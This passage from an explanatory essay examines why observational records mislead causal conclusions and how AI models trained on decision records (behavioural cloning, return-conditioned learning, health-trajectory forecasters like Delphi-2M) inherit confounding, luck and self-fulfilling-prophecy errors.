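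Dropout can also weaken an experiment. The evaluation of the job-training programme covered about 6,600 people, but LaLonde had data on only 722 men and fewer than 1,200 women. Some people were missing because the evaluators interviewed only a random subset to save money, which did not bias the comparison. But many others did not complete their follow-up interviews, which could have biased the result despite the lottery, as in the earlier example of the survey about a new city.

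Experiments can also be narrow and short. Nearly two thirds of the employees invited to join the Illinois study declined, and 30 months may be too short a time to see whether exercise classes prevent heart disease. Two studies of different people can disagree and both be right. Wang and colleagues mention emulations that used the records of American military veterans, where 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the original trial. The results disagreed, which might reflect confounding, a difference between men and women, or both.

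Even randomised trials don't always agree with one another. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* cites research comparing trials that took their outcomes from routine health records with trials that collected their own outcome data. The ratio between their results was 0.80, further from 1 (perfect agreement) than the 0.92 between observational studies and trials. How researchers measure an outcome can apparently matter as much, on average, as whether they randomised the treatment.

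These objections are strong for the medical comparisons but do much less to defend the observational estimates in the other three cases. LaLonde used the same trained men for both estimates and measured their earnings in the same year. The Facebook study estimated the effect of the same campaigns on the same exposed users, and the Illinois study drew on the same workforce and programme. A narrow sample or short follow-up would limit how well either estimate applies to other people and later years, but it wouldn't make the two estimates differ. A longer study also wouldn't have removed the $1,384 gap that existed before the wellness programme began.

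An experiment's narrowness can be a reason to use observational evidence as well. Wang and colleagues describe researchers who first use observational data to emulate a trial among patients like its participants. If the results agree, they apply the same design to people the trial left out, such as pregnant women or older patients with several illnesses. The agreement makes the second estimate more credible but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. A doctor may choose between two drugs mainly on price for a healthy 50-year-old, but choose for a frail 85-year-old based on how well she seems likely to cope, which the record may not show.

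## What AI systems learn from decision records

An AI model trained on a decision record has no more access to the missing outcomes than a human analyst does. What it learns depends on the training goal. Developers can train it to copy the recorded choices, to copy only the choices that ended well, or to forecast what happens next.

### Copying what people did

In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, a model learns to predict an expert's action from the recorded circumstances and then takes the action it predicts. If the expert used information that the record omits, the model learns how often the expert took each action but not why.

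In Gao and Yin's example of two patient groups, doctors who acted on an unrecorded sign achieved an average benefit of 1.2 points. In the record, all these patients look the same and half received treatment, so a model that imitates the doctors treats a random half. Its average benefit is 0.75 points, less than the doctors' 1.2 or the 1.0 from treating everyone. A test on held-back cases would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts the treatment rate exactly.

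Extra information can also make imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees only the road, while the other also sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second model can predict the driver's braking from the light, but it mistakes this effect of braking for the cause. When the model itself drives, it fails to brake because the light comes on only after it has braked.

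To test this, de Haan and colleagues added an indicator of the player's previous action to several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the model given this indicator predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately than the model without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. Models given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than models without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

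A life log would contain many signs that predict a decision without being reasons for it. For example, people who are about to move have boxes in the hall, so a model could use the boxes to predict moves very well.

De Haan and colleagues propose training a model that can act on any subset of the recorded details, then finding the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying the options out. Either approach collects information that the record lacks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that their tests used simplified settings with a misleading clue added on purpose. It offers a method for models that copy the previous action. This method requires no new interaction during training because the researchers already know which clue is misleading.

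### Taking an action as evidence

A model that predicts an expert perfectly can still make mistakes once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that omit this knowledge, and in every recording the opened box contains the prize.

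When the model predicts the result of the expert's choice, it is right to predict a prize whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose a box itself, it can only choose at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. In the notation used earlier, P(prize | A = box 1) is 1, but P(prize | do(A = box 1)) is ½.

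A hospital model could make the same mistake. If surgeons operate mainly on robust patients, a recorded operation is evidence that the patient was robust. A model that recommends an operation, adds it to the patient's file and then forecasts survival would in effect treat the patient as more robust than before.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that has learned the expert's habits starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the probability for machine 3 rises to 60%, and the loss lowers it only to 33%, which is still higher than before the play. If the model updates only on the loss, the probability falls to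 about 8%.

The paper shows three runs of 20 plays for each kind of model. Models that counted their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, while models that counted only the results ended mainly on the best machine in all three.

One solution is to let the model choose its own actions during training while an expert says what they would have done in the same position. A fixed record can't supply those answers because it shows only what the expert did in situations the expert faced. According to Ortega and colleagues, even a record of every possible sequence would have this problem, and solving it requires assumptions about the hidden circumstances. They add that the error is small when the model's observations reveal those circumstances.

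### Copying what worked

Choosing a goal can produce the same error. If a model predicts what an expert would have done in a case that ended well, it acts as if the circumstances were the ones that usually accompany good results.

Many systems use goals in this way. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. A user then enters the reward they want, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much simpler network trained in the same way performs about as well on most standard tasks, so conditioning on the reward, rather than the transformer design, seems to explain the method's success.

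The method works poorly when results depend on luck. Suppose 1,000 people face the same choice. Half take a gamble that yields +10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, and half choose a safe option that yields +1. The average result across all 1,000 people is −3.5. The table shows what happens if a model copies the people who reached a given target.

| Target | People who reached it | Share of them who gambled | Average result of copying them |
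|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 50 | 100% | −8 |
| Anything above zero | 550 | 9% | +0.2 |
| +1 | 500 | 0% | +1 |

Only gamblers ever got +10, so a model asked for +10 always gambles. Its average result is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, because it copies the 50 gamblers who won, while another 450 made the same choice and lost. A larger record would contain winners and losers in the same proportions, so the model would still gamble.

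Setting a lower target works in this case, but not always. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses a game in which a safe option always pays 1, while a risky option sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the players who get 1 have taken the risk, so copying them gives an average of −0.17. The paper proves that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a history reached the target doesn't change the probabilities of the chance events in it.

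*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which no target outcome makes a model always choose the better option. Suppose a good option succeeds 90% of the time but 10% of people choose it, while a bad option succeeds 10% of the time and 90% choose it. Each option then accounts for 9 successes per 100 people, so a model trained on these records and asked for success picks each option half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is much better than the 18% success rate in the records, but well short of the 90% it would reach by always choosing the good option.

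Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the average result can fall below the target:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of histories that reached the target, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point. If nothing is random, the shortfall is zero. With ten steps, a 1% chance of an unusual result at each, and a target that 10% of histories reached, the limit on the shortfall is 12 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum score is 10.

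Long histories cause problems even when outcomes don't depend on luck. A model that copies whole successful histories needs examples in which someone made every choice well, whereas other methods can combine a good start from one history with a good finish from another. In one of the paper's examples, a model that copies whole histories would need on the order of ten billion histories of 20 steps to learn the better first move, because most people who made that move followed it with poor choices, which made it look worse than the alternative.

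### Separating luck from choice

Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER. It sorts histories into groups that reflect what people did but not how chance events turned out. It then labels each history with its group's average result instead of its own. In the gambling example, every gambler would get the label −8 and everyone else +1, so a model asked for the best available result would choose not to gamble.

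ESPER raised average scores on three games in which the best possible average is 1. The score rose from −0.02 to 1.0 on a gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048. A standard method that estimates the value of each action also scored 1.0 on the gambling game, but only 0.61 on Connect Four and 0.70 on 2048.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER doesn't allow for randomness in the rewards and can blend two very different strategies that have the same average. Their method learns a summary of how each history continued, with a penalty if the summary reveals anything about later events that the recorded past and the action don't already predict. It did much better than the Decision Transformer in games with a lot of chance.

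Both repairs remove luck but not confounding. If we grouped the 1,000 workers by whether they quit and labelled each with their group's average, quitters would get 62% and stayers 48%. The model would then recommend quitting, although quitting lowers satisfaction by 10 percentage points. Averaging within each group doesn't remove the effect of the workers' savings and support, because these also influenced who quit.

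*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a more favourable result: exactly copying the actions in successful histories can't lower the success rate, though it may barely raise it. For example, if two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and people choose them equally often, copying the successes closes only 1% of the gap between the current success rate and the rate from always choosing the better option.

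The guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as success. A model that copies people who got +10 in the gambling example raises the chance of getting +10 from 5% to 10%, as Russo predicts, but the average result falls from −3.5 to −8. In Russo's own example, 99 options have volatile results averaging 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. At first, raising the threshold for success helps to pick out the reliable option. Beyond a certain point, only the volatile options ever exceed the threshold, and copying the successes lowers the average result.

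The proof also assumes that people's choices depended only on recorded circumstances. Of the 550 satisfied workers, 310 had quit, so a model that copied the satisfied workers would have 56% of workers quit instead of 50%. The records don't show who had support, so the model would choose who quits at random, and satisfaction would fall from 55% to 54.4%, even though the guarantee rules out any drop.

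These conditions are easier to meet when developers train a language model on its own successful answers, a common practice that Russo also covers. The model chooses each word based only on the text so far, and the result of adding that word isn't random. A checker can also mark the answer to a mathematics problem right or wrong. Records of people's careers or marriages have none of these properties.

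### Forecasting health and life histories

Some of the largest models trained on decision records treat a person's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words, and predict what comes next. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which was trained on the records of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. Delphi-2M predicts a person's rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death from their past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

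The model's average ranking score was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c. When it simulated the lives of about 63,000 people from the age of 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for forecasts from age and sex alone. After 20 years, the figure was below 14%. The model was much more accurate at forecasting rates across the whole population than at forecasting diagnoses for individuals.

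In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues presented life2vec, a model that learned from Danish registers of health, work, income and residence. It predicted early death and answers to personality questions. Epic, an American company that supplies hospital record systems, has built models on Cosmos, its pooled database of patient records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports that these models generally matched or beat single-purpose models across 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses, and that larger versions did better.

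Shmatko and colleagues evaluate Delphi-2M as a forecaster and report that it learned biases from its training data. Its list of events contains diagnoses but no drugs or operations, so it cannot compare treatments. The list does include smoking, and the model's simulations closely match the recorded differences in disease between heavy smokers and others. But part of each difference may come from income, work or diet rather than from smoking.

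Models that do include treatments also simulate doctors' decisions in every future they generate. In their review of 119 studies, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on records of care can fail to separate the biology of a disease from the behaviour of clinicians. They distinguish forecasting under the care patients actually received from estimating what would happen under different care. The second task needs the assumptions described earlier for sequences of decisions.

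Editing a simulated history still depends on those assumptions. One research team trained a model on the records of more than 300,000 patients and used it to simulate a week in hospital for people with COVID-19. When the team changed a patient's recorded age or blood-test results, the forecasts shifted in line with medical knowledge. One test measured C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, so a lower recorded value is evidence of a milder illness. A drug that lowered the protein without treating the illness would produce the same recorded value but would not improve the patient's prospects.

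Adding a treatment to a simulated history creates the problem that Ortega and colleagues describe. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are getting worse, inserting it makes the simulated patient look sicker, and the forecast may make the drug appear harmful.

### Simulated percentages

Some researchers doubt whether these models are ready even for forecasting. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) summarises a commentary that Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital, a model might generate 100 possible futures and report a 60% risk if 60 of them include a return. That share of simulated futures may not match how often such patients really return.

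The three researchers want developers to check whether patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome about 30% of the time. They also call for testing models on rare events and unfamiliar groups of patients, reporting how often a model fails to finish a timeline, and auditing for shortcuts such as relying on discharge codes. They place current models roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020.

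Simulated percentages can be accurate, though. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a simulator, trained on more than 200 million clinical records, that closely matched the rates of real events and accurately estimated their probabilities. Such accuracy would address much of the commentary's concern, but a doctor still couldn't tell from a 60% risk whether the patient should stay in hospital longer.

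### When acting on an accurate forecast does harm

A forecast can accurately predict patients' outcomes under current care and still cause deaths when doctors use it to change that care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, analyses this danger, with radiotherapy for advanced cancer as one example. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours may also respond best to radiation. If doctors reserve radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, they may withhold it from those who would benefit most.

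Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 patients, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. A model correctly forecasts one-year survival of 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% for the rest. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to anyone whose forecast is below 50%. Without it, only 10% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive the year.

| Policy | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Model's ranking score |
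|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Treat only patients with a good forecast | 10% | 70% | 0.81 |

The policy causes thirty more deaths, and the model's ranking score rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model had improved. The deaths make the decision that caused them look correct, as they did for the patients whose doctors withdrew life support.

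Comparing forecasts with actual survival would reveal a problem at first, since the model predicted 40% and only 10% survived. If the developers then retrained the model on the new records, it would forecast 10%, which would match actual survival, but the policy would remain. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after a hospital adopts it can't have been useful for decisions, because using it has changed nothing. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare survival under the two policies, ideally in a randomised trial.

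### The argument from scale

Some people may hope that larger records and models will solve these problems. The argument is that a record could come to include everything that affects people's choices and outcomes, and a large enough model could learn to predict all of it. To predict that well, the model would have to represent how the world works, including what each choice does to the person who makes it. Somebody could then ask the model which choices serve people well.

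A record that captured every reason for a choice would remove hidden confounders, but it would also eliminate overlap, because people with the same recorded circumstances would all have made the same choice. The model would have to estimate the outcome of the other choice from people in different circumstances, and its accuracy would depend on how it generalised from them.

There is less reason to expect that a model that predicts outcomes well has also learned what causes them. The two worlds that produced the same record of 1,000 workers also have the same best forecast, so a model can make that forecast perfectly without learning whether quitting helps or harms. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, no amount of observational data would settle every such question.

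Richer data leave fewer rival explanations when an action has an immediate effect and almost nothing else changes. Video of thousands of people flicking light switches, for example, would make it very hard to believe that the switches do nothing. Richer data help less with a marriage or a career, because the effects are slow and many other things change along the way. Training may also favour simple explanations, but that preference is an assumption that can't be confirmed from the record. The simplest explanation of the workers' record is that quitting makes people happier, and that may be wrong.

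Even a model that represents the effects of choices might not report them, because training rewards it for predicting what people did or what happened to them. If someone asks whether to quit, the model might answer based on what similar people chose, or on how satisfied the people who quit were. To teach it to answer causal questions, developers would need examples with correct answers, which decision records don't contain. They would also have to specify what counts as serving someone well.

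### Causal knowledge from text

Books and articles are a better source for language models than decision records, because they contain experimental results, explanations of mechanisms and discussions of why some comparisons mislead. A model trained on text about the Women's Health Initiative can reproduce that trial's finding that hormone therapy did not protect women's hearts, without inferring it from patients' files. The theorem about observational data doesn't rule this out, because the text includes the results of interventions.

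There is evidence that language models can predict unpublished experimental results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments with more than 105,000 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in the training data.

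This is impressive, and newer models may do better. But the experiments mostly measured how people answered questions soon after reading something, not how a career change affects someone over ten years. Predictions can also correlate highly with the measured effects even if every prediction is too large. For most major life choices, there are few experiments for a model to learn from or for researchers to check its predictions against. The text that models learn from also contains confounded findings. A model trained only on writing from before 2002 would probably have predicted that hormone therapy protects the heart, as many doctors then believed.

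Models can also learn how to run experiments from text or recordings. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a model to imitate an expert who first experimented on a small system of linked variables and then used the findings to reach a goal. The model never acted during training, but when the researchers let it act on new systems, it ran its own experiments and used causal links absent from its training data. Language models could also pick up such strategies from a few worked examples, especially when the examples included explanations.

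The result depends on training examples that showed somebody experimenting, and on the model being able to experiment before it had to decide. Decision records usually provide neither. An AI adviser might be able to experiment with small, repeatable choices, for example by having a user alternate between two bedtimes for a month, but it can't have the same person both take and decline a job abroad at 30.

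*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, provides the most general support for the argument from scale. They prove that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions across a large enough range of changed environments must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate that model must be. In principle, researchers could reconstruct it by observing how the agent's decisions change from one environment to another.

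The proof assumes an agent that already copes with those changes, and it does not show that training on a record will produce one. The changes have to include interventions on the variables that matter to the decision. Accurate forecasts for new patients in the same hospitals don't show that a model can cope with such interventions, because the same doctors are still deciding who gets which treatment. The pneumonia models passed tests of that kind while predicting that asthma lowered the risk of death. A relevant test would have been to send asthmatic patients home and compare their death rate with the forecast, but the models were supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.
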